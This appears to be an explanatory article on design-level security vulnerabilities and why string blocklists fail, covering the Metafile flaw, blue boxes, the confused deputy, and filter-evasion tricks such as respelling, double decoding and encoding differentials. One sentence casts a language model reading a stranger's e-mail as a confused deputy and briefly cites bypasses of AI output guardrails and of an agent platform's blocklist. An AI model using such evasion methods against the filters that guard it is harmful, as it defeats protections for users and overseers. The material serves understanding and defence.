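# Vulnerabilities that come from a system working as designed, and what string filters can and cannot fix

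## Vulnerabilities that are not coding errors

A software vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone use a computer system in ways its owners did not mean to allow. Many vulnerabilities come from programming mistakes, such as a missing check, which the software's maker can fix by correcting the code and releasing an update. Design-level vulnerabilities remain even when every component does exactly what its specification requires. Databases, browsers, image formats and AI systems have all had them, and they are hard to repair because no single line of code is wrong. Defenders have often resorted to blocking the text of attacks they have already seen, which works until an attacker rewords the attack.

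### Basic terms

A security policy is a set of rules, written or implied, about who may do what with a system. A hospital might have a written rule that only pharmacists can change prescriptions. A home computer's policy is mostly unwritten, but nearly everyone would agree that a picture sent by e-mail should not be allowed to install programs.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949; Shirey, 2007) defines a vulnerability as a "flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation, or operation and management" that someone could use to violate the security policy. This standard definition covers design and operation as well as code, so an administrator who never changes a factory password creates a vulnerability in an otherwise sound product. Shirey adds that most systems have vulnerabilities and remain usable. An owner can tolerate a vulnerability if attacks are very difficult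 or bring the attacker little. If the system is widely used and the attack is easy and well understood, somebody will probably try it.

An exploit is a way of using a vulnerability to cause harm, and the payload is the input, usually text but sometimes a file, that carries the exploit. A patch is a software change that the maker distributes to remove a vulnerability. A system's trust model is its set of rules about which sources may give commands, which may supply data, and which may use each of its powers. Programmers seldom write the trust model down in one place, and it can go out of date while the code stays the same.

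### The Windows Metafile case

At the end of December 2005, attackers were taking over fully patched Windows XP computers by getting them to display a picture. The CERT Coordination Center published a warning, *Microsoft Windows Metafile handler SETABORTPROC GDI Escape vulnerability* (2005), on 28 December, one day after the problem became public.

The pictures were Windows Metafiles, which store a list of drawing commands (draw this line, fill that rectangle) instead of the finished image that a JPEG stores. Windows carries out the commands one after another, so that the picture suits whatever screen or printer it goes to. *Inside the WMF Backdoor* (Russinovich, 2006) therefore described the format as a script. Its commands belong to the graphics device interface (GDI), the part of Windows that draws.

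SetAbortProc is a GDI command for cancelling print jobs rather than for drawing. Early versions of Windows used cooperative multitasking, in which a program kept the processor until it gave it up, so a program busy printing could not also watch for a click on "Cancel". SetAbortProc worked around this by letting the application register its own routine, which Windows called at intervals during the print job to check whether to continue.

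Around 1990, Windows 3.0 introduced metafiles, and Microsoft's developers let these files use the GDI commands, including SetAbortProc. Microsoft's own account, *Looking at the WMF issue, how did it get there* (Toulouse, 2006), traces the vulnerability to this step. A running application that registers a cancel routine points to its own code, but a file has no such routine to point to, so Windows looked for the code in the file itself. *Inside the Windows Meta File format* (Ferrie, 2006) explains that Windows registered whatever code the record contained and called it before processing each later record. The creator of an image could therefore run a program on the computer of anyone who viewed it.

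According to Toulouse, Windows at that time "completely trusted" Metafile records. That was defensible while Metafiles came from the user's own programs or a box of clip art, but not after pictures began coming from strangers over the internet. The general rule did not change, though some parts of Windows made exceptions. Internet Explorer would not process any record in the same family as SetAbortProc, and Windows 98 skipped the command unless it was printing. But a web page could make Internet Explorer pass a Metafile to the standard Windows picture viewer, which processed the record while converting the image into a printable form.

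Before the patch was released, Microsoft advised users to switch off the picture viewer, which closed the known routes through the web but did not protect against a Metafile inside a Word document. The CERT Coordination Center found that Google's desktop search program could set off the attack just by indexing a malicious file. Another stopgap, blocking files whose names ended in ".wmf", did not work because Windows recognises a Metafile by its contents, so an attacker could give the file a different ending. The renamed file is a simple case of a variant, a differently written payload with the same harmful effect.

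Microsoft (2006) released the patch on 5 January. It removed a feature by ending support for the SetAbortProc record in Metafile images, so images could no longer supply a cancel routine. Applications could still register cancel routines directly.

The feature looked so odd that Steve Gibson, a software developer and podcaster, proposed that Microsoft had planted it as a backdoor. Russinovich went through the Windows code and rejected the theory. Windows called the routine at the points where a cancel check made sense, and a Microsoft article from 1992 described the behaviour as being by design. He concluded that the behaviour was intentional and that the danger came from poor design. He could only guess why the code sat inside the file, and he doubted that the designers had pictured anyone saving such files to disk. "By design" is therefore accurate in a limited sense. Developers chose to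 support the command in Metafiles and wrote Windows to run code from the record, but nobody has produced evidence that they meant pictures from strangers to carry programs.

### Bugs, flaws and the quarrel over the words

Gary McGraw, chief technology officer of the software security consultancy Cigital, used the Metafile case as his main example in a March 2006 magazine column. He divided security defects into bugs, or mistakes in the implementation, and flaws, or mistakes in the design. Reviewers find bugs by reading code, increasingly with automatic scanners. To find flaws, they have to think through how an attacker might use features that work. He thought the Metafile problem surprised Microsoft because the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on security but aimed most of the effort at bugs.

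Specialists on the Secure Coding mailing list had objected to McGraw's vocabulary the month before. In an exchange preserved in *Bugs and flaws* (Steven, 2006), Crispin Cowan of Novell argued that "bug" and "flaw" are "exactly synonyms" and that McGraw was creating confusing jargon. Cowan accepted the underlying distinction but wanted plainer names for it, "implementation flaws" and "design flaws". Chris Wysopal made a similar request, borrowing the term "design defect" from manufacturing.

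Crocker (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, raised a more basic objection, denying that the manufacturing comparison holds at all. A factory can make a bad bolt from a good drawing, but software has no such stage because instructions execute predictably, so Crocker regarded coding errors as low-level design errors. Jeff Williams argued that one mistake can be in the requirements, the design and the code at once. McGraw agreed that the range between his two terms was slippery.

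John Steven, a colleague of McGraw's at Cigital, gave the most useful answer because he asked what the label is for. His example was a web application built with Struts, a Java toolkit. From the one file that defined a privileged function, he could tell that the lead developer had given too little thought to who was authorised to do what. If the reviewer reports this as a bug, the team repairs that file quickly and may leave the same mistake elsewhere. If the reviewer reports it as a flaw, the team has to rework authorisation across the whole application, which takes more effort but is more likely to catch every instance. Steven treated recurring problems as flaws and problems with an obvious quick repair as bugs. When a problem fitted both descriptions, he advised making the quick repair first and then looking more closely at the design. His example also counts against McGraw's flat statement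 in the same thread that nobody can find design flaws by staring at code.

McGraw also estimated how software security problems divide between bugs and flaws, and this estimate needs more caution than his definitions do. The glossary of his 2006 book attributes 50% of the problems to design-level defects, and his column puts the ratio at "about half-half". In the column, he supported the estimate by saying that he and Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, had discussed the division many times. In a later piece, *Getting Past the Bug Parade*, he based it on his own experience and Microsoft's. He gave no sample, count or rule for classifying doubtful cases in any of these places. The later piece also concedes that bugs and flaws are two ends of a spectrum, so the ratio depends on where one draws the line between them. McGraw's firm also sold design reviews. The figure is best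 read as an experienced practitioner's impression that design gets too little attention. Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws*, a report by an IEEE Computer Society group that included McGraw, kept the two definitions and argued for design review without using the 50% figure.

### The perfect-implementation test

Suppose flawless programmers rewrote the software from the same specification. If an attacker could still violate the security policy in the same way, the vulnerability is in the design, and more careful programming will not remove it. Otherwise, it is in the code. This test avoids much of the dispute over terminology.

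A buffer overflow is a coding error. A buffer is a fixed-size stretch of memory. In an overflow, the program copies in more data than the buffer can hold, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, sometimes in a way that gives an attacker control. In November 2005, two months before the Metafile patch, Microsoft (2005) repaired the same graphics component and gave the cause as an "unchecked buffer". Ferrie counted 15 overflow conditions across eight functions. A perfect implementation would compare the size of the data with the size of the buffer before copying, which would prevent the attack without changing the format or stopping any legitimate picture from displaying.

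The Metafile's cancel routine was vulnerable in Wine as well as in Windows. Wine is a project that reproduces the functions of Windows on other operating systems with its own code. OSV's *CVE-2006-0106*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that Wine implemented the SetAbortProc command for Metafiles and had "the same vulnerability" as Windows "in a different codebase". Wine's developers reproduced the vulnerability because they set out to copy what Windows did, and the vulnerability was part of that behavior.

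WEP, an early scheme for encrypting wireless networks, is a mixed case. Shirey's entry on it describes several flaws in the design and says that WEP often suffered from flawed implementation and management too. The design protects each message with a CRC, a checksum for catching accidental transmission errors. Anyone can calculate a CRC without knowing a secret, so it is poor protection against deliberate changes to a message. Better programming could fix the faults of a particular wireless card, but the card would still be open to attacks on WEP itself. In a case like this, the test has to be applied to each weakness separately, because some are bugs and others are design flaws.

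Crocker's objection exposes a weakness in the test, which needs a specification and can give a different result depending on the document one picks. If the code itself counts as the specification, every overflow becomes a design decision. The sensible choice is the description that a second team would work from, but even that can be ambiguous. Microsoft's published Metafile specification describes SetAbortProc as setting an "application-defined" function for cancelling a print job. A strict reader could argue from that adjective that a perfect implementation would never have accepted a function defined by the file, which would make the Metafile case a coding error. The history favours the other reading, since Windows looked for the code in the record on purpose and the patch had to remove a feature.

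### Where institutions draw the line

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for web security, publishes a widely used list of the ten main risks to web applications. Since 2021 the list has had a category for insecure design. The category's text, *Insecure Design*, contains the idea behind the test: a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because nobody created the controls needed to defend against the attack. One example in shoulder.dev's *Insecure Design* is a password-reset page with no limit on attempts. The category ranked fourth in 2021 and is sixth in the current edition, as MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* shows. CPO Magazine reports that OWASP's researchers credit the fall partly to general improvement in secure design.

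OWASP's category is narrower than the class of design-level vulnerabilities. It centres on missing or ineffective controls, and OWASP lists injection separately. The injection entry includes SQL injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database command even though the database engine follows its specification. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of weakness types, forbids using OWASP's category to classify real vulnerabilities.

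The CVE Program assigns the catalogue numbers by which the industry refers to publicly known vulnerabilities, so it has to decide individual cases. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability partly as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules contain no general exemption for intended behaviour. Insecure default settings should normally count as vulnerabilities, though the organisations that assign numbers may leave out defaults that are well documented and widely known. These organisations may also recognise a new vulnerability in an unchanged product because attitudes have changed. The rules' example is the use of protocols that send everything unencrypted.

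One rule, close to the perfect-implementation test, covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use the specification, each known vulnerable implementation gets its own number. If there isn't, they all share one, because the fault is in the specification. Under another rule, getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not ordinarily count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a vulnerability of its own. A rewritten attack that evades a filter therefore does not normally get a new number, because the number is assigned to the weakness behind the filter.

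Microsoft publishes *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* to tell researchers which reports will lead to a security update. The vulnerability must violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and it must be severe enough. A security boundary separates code and data that have different levels of trust. The document lists ten, including the boundaries between one user and another and between a website and the rest of the computer. It also lists things that people commonly mistake for boundaries. The best known is the step from administrator to kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft reasons that administrators already control the machine's security and can switch off protections or uninstall updates, so a boundary between them and the kernel would protect little.

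Microsoft has a separate category for what it calls defence-in-depth features. One example is User Account Control, which prompts the user for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. These features may have limitations by design, and by default Microsoft does not issue an update when somebody finds a way to bypass one. It argues that a bypass alone poses no direct risk, because the attacker still needs a vulnerability in a security boundary or a trick such as deceiving the user.

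### "Working as intended"

When a software maker answers a vulnerability report with "working as intended", it is claiming that the component does what its specification requires, and also judging that the specification's trust model is acceptable and will stay. A reporter can agree that the component follows its specification and still reject that judgement.

The administrator-to-kernel rule has produced that disagreement. SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* reports that researchers at the security company SafeBreach found that an attacker with administrator rights could replace repaired kernel components with old, vulnerable ones. They argued that Microsoft's rule was too narrow, because malicious software often obtains administrator rights too and can then install a rootkit, a hidden program that disables the machine's defences. Microsoft's argument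 is strong when the administrator is the machine's owner, but much weaker when a program the owner never meant to run has obtained administrator rights.

Software makers do not make the final decision on what counts as a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, a maker that assigns numbers for its own products gets the first opportunity to decide. If it declines to number a publicly disclosed problem, or does not reply within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide for itself and can have another organisation assign the number. The number records the problem but does not force the maker to change the product. When Toulouse explained for Microsoft in January 2006 that the Metafile's cancel routine had served an important function when it was introduced, the company had already removed it.

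## Why there is no faulty line to correct

Microsoft ended the Metafile attacks by removing one command from the file format. Makers can't remove many design-level vulnerabilities as easily, because attackers use the same feature as everyone else.

Turning a feature into an attack usually takes only a few steps. Input from someone the system has no reason to trust reaches an interpreter, meaning any component that turns input into action, such as a database engine, a browser or a telephone switch. The interpreter acts on the input with the system's authority instead of the sender's. Nothing it receives shows who asked for what, so it has no basis for rejecting the input. In SQL injection, for example, the database engine receives a single command that doesn't mark which words a visitor supplied. Two older cases, one in the telephone network and one on a shared computer, followed the same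 steps, and in both the owners tried more than one repair.

### Control tones on the voice line

A long-distance telephone call passes through several switching offices, connected by lines called trunks. The offices have to exchange signals about which trunks are free and which number the caller wants. AT&T's Bell System, which ran most of the American network, long sent nearly all of these signals over the same channel as the conversation. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, describe this as the most practical and economical method the technology of the time allowed. A steady 2,600-hertz tone marked a trunk as idle, and pairs of tones stood for the digits of a number.

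Using tones made good engineering sense. A tone in the voice range can travel wherever a voice can, while direct-current signals would have needed expensive repeaters along the way, as Stein (1977) points out in *Toll fraud eliminator for telephone systems*, a patent for a fraud detector. But callers can also put sounds into the voice channel. Some could whistle the idle tone, and others bought or built a "blue box", a small device that generated all the control tones. The name came from the colour of the first one found, in 1961, according to Gum and Oxford in *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in a Bell System magazine.

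*The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990) describes the trick. The user first called a number that cost little or nothing, such as directory assistance, and the local office recorded that number for billing. The user then played the idle tone, which made the equipment at the far end of the trunk drop the call and prepare for a new one. The local office kept the line open because the user had not hung up. The user could now send the tones for a different number and talk for as long as he liked, while the billing record still showed the cheap call.

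Every piece of equipment in this sequence did what its designers intended. The far end was supposed to clear the trunk when it received the idle tone, and the local office was supposed to wait for the caller to hang up. Stein notes that the receiving equipment could not distinguish a blue box's tones from those of a legitimate control centre.

AT&T could not make the network reject the tones, so it pursued the people who sent them. In 1962 it began a secret monitoring programme called Greenstar. Phil Lapsley, who wrote a history of telephone hacking, says the programme eventually tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million. In the interview *Their only crime was curiosity*, he says AT&T wanted to find out how common the fraud was before deciding whether to rebuild the network.

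Investigating individual cases took a lot of work. *Kenneth Herbert Hanna and Nathan Modell, Appellants, v. United States of America* (Rives, 1968), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the company caught Hanna, a Miami bookmaker whose telephone had made over 500 calls to directory information in 27 days. An engineer attached a sensor to Hanna's line, where the idle tone would not normally occur, and a counter soon began to register. This was not proof, because a high-pitched scream can come close to the tone's 2,600 hertz, so the company added a tape recorder that ran for 35 to 45 seconds after each tone.

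The court at first threw out the convictions, ruling that the recordings violated the privacy of communications. On rehearing, Judge Rives, who had written the first opinion, concluded that it was wrong on both the facts and the law, and the court upheld the convictions. The company had argued that it was legally required to bill all its customers alike and that there was "no alternative at this state of the art" to recording part of each illegal call.

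A telephone line also does not identify the person using it. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony from a national commission on wiretapping in the 1970s. In Las Vegas, FBI agents with a search warrant waited near a suspect's home until they heard by radio that the blue box was in use. The agent who described this had spent ten years in Chicago and thought it would be almost impossible in a large city. AT&T's lawyer put the company's total at about a thousand cases in a decade. Gum and Oxford report 160 arrests and 144 convictions for 1976, but those figures don't show how many users the company never noticed, and the network continued to accept tones from anybody.

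A separate channel for control signals ended the problem. In May 1976 the Bell System connected an office in Madison, Wisconsin, to one in Chicago with a data link that carried the signals for many trunks and that callers could not reach. On a call controlled this way, a 2,600-hertz tone no longer worked as a control signal. Flory calls this the permanent solution and says the company had rejected it in the 1950s as too costly and difficult.

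Fraud was only one reason for the change. Ritchie and Menard mention it in half a sentence, among complaints that tone signalling was slow (a call over several trunks could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect), carried too little information and needed expensive equipment at both ends of every voice channel. Engineers had known about these limits for years, but the old electromechanical offices worked well with tones and represented a very large investment. A replacement began to look practical only in the early 1960s, when the company was developing electronic switches. Even then, it planned to have about 80% of the trunks between long-distance offices converted by 1985.

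Wiretap designers repeated the mistake. In *Signaling vulnerabilities in wiretapping systems* (2005), Sherr, Cronin and colleagues showed that many police wiretaps relied on unprotected signals in the voice channel. The person under surveillance could stop the recording by imitating those signals.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

The second case has no shared channel. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output.

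Tymshare's staff later wanted statistics on which language features people used. They had the compiler write these to a file in the system directory where it was stored, and gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

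Hardy goes through the checks that might have prevented this. The compiler could have refused to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to the system directory, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with rightful access to it might want output there. It could have refused the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The operating system's check was not wrong either, because the compiler had permission to write in the directory and needed it for the statistics.

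The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when finished. Hardy says it became wrong when Tymshare granted the license, so the mistake was in a change that did not touch the code. To foresee the consequences, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Limiting the license to the statistics file would have saved the billing records, but it would not have removed the vulnerability. A user could still have named the statistics file as the destination and destroyed it, and Hardy reminds his readers that this file needs protection too.

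Norm Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. He called it a confused deputy, a program that its caller tricks into using authority the caller lacks. The description also fits a language model that reads a stranger's e-mail while it has access to its owner's files.

Tymshare's first repair was a new operating-system function that let a program "switch hats" by choosing which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. Under the user's authority, a request to open the billing file would fail. Some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and programs had powers besides file access that the function did not cover.

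Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing records has no token for them to give it, so the attack fails. The compiler holds its own token for the statistics file and uses it only there. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS system was built on this idea. He says such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones but gives no measurements.

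### The argument that patching cannot work

The two cases suggest a general argument for why design-level vulnerabilities resist patching. It has four premises:

1. The harmful use and the legitimate use run the same code.
2. The component lacks the information it would need to tell them apart.
3. Harmful inputs have no fixed spelling.
4. Other people's software depends on the behaviour.

Each premise rules out a different repair. If the code is shared, the maker cannot delete the harmful part. If the information is missing, a new check has nothing to examine. If the spelling varies, nobody can write a complete blocklist (a list of forbidden inputs, with everything else allowed). If other software depends on the feature, the maker cannot simply remove it.

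The premise that legitimate and harmful uses share the same code held at Tymshare, where the same instructions wrote debugging output to a user's own file and to the billing file. It was only half true of the Metafile. Applications and pictures used the same cancel function but reached it by different routes, so Microsoft could close one of them. Someone looking only at the function would have thought the two uses were inseparable.

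Even where legitimate use and an attack run the same code, that does not prove much. A login page runs the same code for a right password and a wrong one, and this is no obstacle to security because the password distinguishes the two cases. Shared code is a problem only when nothing in the input distinguishes an attack from legitimate use.

**Missing information.** This is the strongest of the four arguments, and it amounts to a small proof. If a genuine idle tone and an imitation arrive as exactly the same signal, and the check has nothing else to go on, it must treat them alike. It can accept both, which permits the fraud, or refuse both, which stops the trunk from working. Better programming cannot help, because the input contains nothing that distinguishes the two.

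However, the proof applies to a component in a particular place, and Stein's invention shows why the place matters. His detector sat near the caller's end of the trunk, before the equipment that converted direct-current signals into tones. No equipment earlier on the line could send a valid idle tone, so any that appeared there by itself had to be fraudulent, and the detector cut off the call. The far end could not distinguish the same tone from a real one, but the detector could because of where the tone appeared on the line.

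Similarly, the operating system at Tymshare could not distinguish requests made for the user from requests made for the statistics. The compiler's programmers knew the difference because they had written the two parts separately, and the "switch hats" function let the compiler pass that information on. In both cases, the system contained the necessary information, but it was missing where the decision was made.

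Dangerous inputs have no fixed spelling. Hardy, for example, objected to blocking the billing file by name because the list of dangerous names would grow with every sensitive file. The problem is even harder when the input is a program, since no procedure can decide for every possible program what it will do.

Telephone networks now have this problem on the separate channel that was supposed to protect them, because it keeps out callers but not someone who has obtained access to the channel. Many carriers use a signalling system called SS7 and put firewalls in front of it to block improper requests, such as those for a subscriber's location. SecurityWeek's *Surveillance Firm Bypasses SS7 Protections to Retrieve User Location* reports that a surveillance company had probably been bypassing these protections since late 2024. Enea's *Managed Signaling Intelligence*, published by a firm that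 sells such protection, explains that the messages used an uncommon encoding that did not formally break the protocol's rules. The aim was for a firewall that could not classify a message to let it through, to avoid disrupting legitimate traffic.

The blue box is an exception because an attacker had little room to vary the input. A user could produce the idle tone with a whistle, a voice or an electronic generator, but it had to be close to 2,600 hertz or the trunk would not respond. Stein's circuit detected tones between 2,550 and 2,650 hertz that lasted about 0.13 seconds. The duration mattered because ordinary conversation contains the same frequencies. At the far end of the trunk, a filter for this tone would also have blocked the company's own signals. A fixed form therefore makes a blocklist possible only where legitimate input does not take the same form.

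At Tymshare, every restriction on opening files broke some legitimate programs, and every new permission created security problems in programs that had been safe. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening files, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". In the telephone network, AT&T itself depended on tones, because all its working equipment was designed around them.

A picture from a stranger had no evident need for the Metafile's cancel routine, and Microsoft withdrew the feature from pictures nine days after the attacks became public. The Bell System's change took more than a decade from the first serious studies to the first connection. Both companies removed a behaviour that attackers relied on, but the Bell System took longer largely because much more depended on the behaviour it removed.

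### What is impossible and what is expensive

Of the four premises, only missing information can make a repair impossible, and only when the component must keep receiving the same input and the legitimate use must keep working. Microsoft gave up the legitimate use when it stopped supporting cancel routines in pictures. AT&T and Tymshare changed the input instead. AT&T's separate channel kept callers' tones from reaching the part of the network that acted on them, and Tymshare's "switch hats" function indicated to the operating system whose authority a request relied on.

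The other premises are weaker. Shared code does not prevent a repair once the component has the information to treat two requests differently. Variable spelling rules out a complete blocklist, but neither the separate channel nor the capability needs a list of bad inputs. Dependence makes a repair slow and expensive, and it can be so expensive that an owner reasonably tolerates the vulnerability for years. Gum and Oxford put the Bell System's provable losses from fraudulent devices at about a million dollars a year, though they thought the true figure might be many times higher. The repair that AT&T had been considering since the 1960s would have cost a billion dollars, according to Lapsley.

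## How a string filter decides and what it misses

String-level filters accept, reject or rewrite input based on its characters, without running it. A filter's list of attacks, like Hardy's list of sensitive files, is hard to complete, and the difficulty depends mostly on the language of the input. A short check can catch every attack if the language is simple enough, but the problem has no general solution for a full programming language.

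### A model of filtering

An interpreter maps each string s to an effect, I(s). A database engine, for example, maps a command to a change in its tables. The security policy forbids some effects, and the attack set, A, consists of every string that produces one of them, including strings nobody has thought of yet.

A filter rejects a set of strings, R. It is complete if R contains the whole attack set (A ⊆ R). Legitimate users send strings from another set, L, and the filter is usable if it rejects none of them (R ∩ L = ∅).

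Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a filter that rejects everything is complete and one that accepts everything is usable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a report on filters for language model output, sets a stricter standard than usability. Its "permissive" filter has to pass every permitted string. A filter can be usable without meeting this standard, because most harmless strings are gibberish that no user would send, and rejecting them does not affect users.

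If a string belongs to both A and L, as the idle tone did at the far end of a telephone trunk, no filter can be both complete and usable.

The attack set also depends on the interpreter, so it can change while the filter stays the same. MITRE's *CWE-184*, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) entry for incomplete blocklists, lists a language-model text generator whose blocklist left out the backslash. Windows uses the backslash to separate folder names and Linux does not, so the omission let attackers delete files on Windows systems.

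### Counting the spellings

A hypothetical company produces its form letters with a small template language. The language prints most text unchanged but treats certain words as commands, and the command "wipe" deletes a customer's record. Authors can write each letter of a command as the plain letter, the letter in parentheses, or a number sign followed by the letter's place in the alphabet. The letter w can therefore be written "w", "(w)" or "#23", and "w(i)pe" and "#23ip(e)" both delete the record.

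Each of the four letters in "wipe" has three forms, so the word has 3^4 = 81 spellings. A ten-letter command would have 3^10 = 59,049. An attacker can get past a blocklist that contains 80 of the 81 spellings of "wipe" by using the remaining one.

However, a programmer can cover all 81 in one line with regular expressions, a common notation for text patterns. The line would express "w, (w) or #23, then i, (i) or #9" and so on, and a line for the ten-letter command is only somewhat longer. A pattern that follows the rules of the language can therefore catch far more variants than a filter that lists strings one at a time.

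Now suppose parentheses can enclose any form of a letter, including its number or a form already in parentheses, so "((w))" and "(#23)" also mean "w". With up to ten layers of parentheses, each letter has 22 forms, so "wipe" has 22^4 = 234,256 spellings. With no limit, it has infinitely many. Log4j, a Java logging library, let users nest expressions in a similar way.

A regular expression, in the strict sense of the term, cannot match every closing parenthesis in a nested spelling to its opening one, because that requires a count with no upper limit and a regular expression has only a fixed amount of memory. But the filter can use a looser pattern that blocks any number of opening parentheses, then the letter in either form, then any number of closing ones. That pattern catches every nested spelling, along with some malformed ones, such as "((w)ipe", that no author needs. A complete blocklist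 is therefore possible even with infinitely many spellings, if its author knows every rule of the language.

### Canonicalization

Canonicalization means reducing all equivalent spellings of an input to one standard form before checking it. For the template language, a program would replace each number with its letter and then strip every layer of parentheses. Every spelling of the command becomes "wipe", so the blocklist needs only one entry. The procedure always finishes, because each step makes the text shorter.

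The filter works only if it covers every rule. Suppose a new version of the language also accepts a caret before a letter, so that "^w" means "w", and nobody updates the filter. Without nesting, "wipe" now has 4^4 = 256 spellings, of which the filter catches the original 81 and misses 175. For a ten-letter command, it misses 989,527 of 1,048,576 spellings, or 94%. An attacker needs only one missed spelling, such as "^wipe".

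File paths have a similar notation. A dot between two slashes means "this same folder", so adding it to a path any number of times doesn't change which file the path refers to. MITRE lists an AI agent platform whose blocklist did not account for these dots, so attackers could get past it and run commands on the operating system.

### Recurring errors

Programmers also sometimes put the steps in the wrong order. MITRE's *CWE-180* covers programs that check an input before canonicalizing it. If the filter searches "w(i)pe" for the word "wipe", it finds nothing, and the template engine then decodes the text and deletes the record. MITRE's example is a program that should open files in only one folder. It checks that the path starts with that folder's name and then works out which file the path refers to. Because paths have a notation for "one folder up", a path can start in the permitted folder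 and lead out of it. The program should instead work out the real location first and check that. The faulty check was an allowlist with a single entry, so this error affects allowlists as well as blocklists.

The same entry warns against decoding an input twice, which is listed separately as CWE-174. For example, decoding the string "(#)23ipe" once removes the parentheses and leaves "#23ipe", which a filter looking for "wipe" will pass. The engine would print a meaningless word if it used that result directly as text, but if another program decodes it again, "#23" becomes "w" and the command reappears after the check.

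Some filters delete forbidden text instead of rejecting the input. Removing "cat" from "ccatat" leaves "cat", because the letters on either side join up. MITRE's *CWE-182* calls this the collapse of data into an unsafe value. In one of its examples, a filter removed a script tag, the marker for program code in a web page, from inside another script tag, which left a working tag behind. GCVE's *CWE 182*, a database copy of the entry, lists the case as CVE-2001-1157. Deleting twice does not fix the problem, since "cccatatat" still leaves "cat" after two rounds. A filter with two forbidden words can also create one by deleting the other: "cdogat" does not contain "cat" until the filter removes "dog". Deletion is safe only if the filter repeats all its checks until nothing changes, and rejecting the input is simpler.

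Character encodings, the rules by which computers store characters as numbers, cause a related error. Unicode, the standard character set, has separate codes for the wide Latin letters common in Japanese text. A filter for the ordinary letters "cat" will pass the wide letters "ｃａｔ", and a later program may convert them to ordinary ones. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) gives an example involving PostgreSQL, a database system. A checking program that assumed one byte per character could accept a string in which the database, using several bytes per character, ended a piece of quoted text early. When two programs read the same string differently, the difference is called a parser differential. MITRE gives the variety of encodings as a reason blocklists are likely to miss something.

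The last common error is leaving a harmful input off the filter's list. If the template language also has a command "erase" that deletes the record, a filter that blocks only "wipe" fails even if it recognises every possible spelling of that word. Canonicalization cannot help, because "wipe" and "erase" are different commands with the same effect. CWE-184 covers this error too. Its real cases include a filter that blocked web addresses beginning with "http" and "https" but not "ftp", and a product that refused to open program files automatically but accepted Windows shortcuts.

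These errors often come one after another. *Blacklist defenses as a breeding ground for vulnerability variants* (Christey, 2006), a mailing-list post, describes an imaginary product vulnerable to cross-site scripting, an attack in which text from one visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser. The maker first removes script tags, so the attacker puts the code in the address of an image. The maker then removes the word that introduces code in an address, so the attacker writes one of its letters as a number. When the maker decodes the text before checking it, the attacker splits the word across two lines, because some browsers ignored the line break.

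The maker then permits only ordinary web addresses for images. The attacker switches to an attribute (an optional setting on a tag) that runs code when the mouse passes over the picture, then to one that might run when the picture loads, and then to the tag for bold text. In the seventh patch, the maker gives up and allows only a short list of tags and attributes.

Two of those attacks, the number and the line break, were respellings that thorough canonicalization would have stopped. The image address, the attributes and the bold tag were other ways to run code. To stop those, the maker would have needed a full list of browser features that run code.

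Christey invented the sequence, but he based his point on a real one that David Litchfield, a security researcher, had just described. Litchfield had got past each new version of the blocklist in Oracle's PL/SQL Gateway, which connects web servers to databases. MITRE's entry also lists real products whose filters stopped at several of these stages, including one that removed only script tags and one that checked only for the word that introduces code.

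### What no filter can decide

Christey's maker could in principle have studied every feature of the browser, but no amount of study is enough when the input is a program in a general-purpose language. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, applies to properties of a program's behavior rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

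The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program deletes the customer's record. To find out whether a program P stops, one could write a new program that simulates P without letting it touch the record, and then deletes the record. The new program deletes the record if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Such a checker therefore cannot exist.

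Fred Cohen (1984) reached a similar result more directly in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. He imagined a procedure D that always correctly determines whether a program is a virus, meaning a program that infects others with copies of itself. He then described a program that runs D on itself. If D returns "virus", the program does nothing harmful, and if D returns "not a virus", it infects other programs, so D is wrong either way. Every detector therefore fails on some program, though an attacker would need to know a good deal about the detector to write that program.

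Cohen also considered ordinary, imperfect detectors. His sample virus began with the line "1234567" to mark files it had already infected. A detector could catch the virus by looking for that line, and the virus's author could defeat the detector by changing the line to "123456". Cohen concluded that for any particular virus, it is possible to build a detector that catches it, and for any particular detector, it is possible to write a virus that evades it. He also described a virus that inserted random, useless statements between its own instructions so that its copies looked different from one another.

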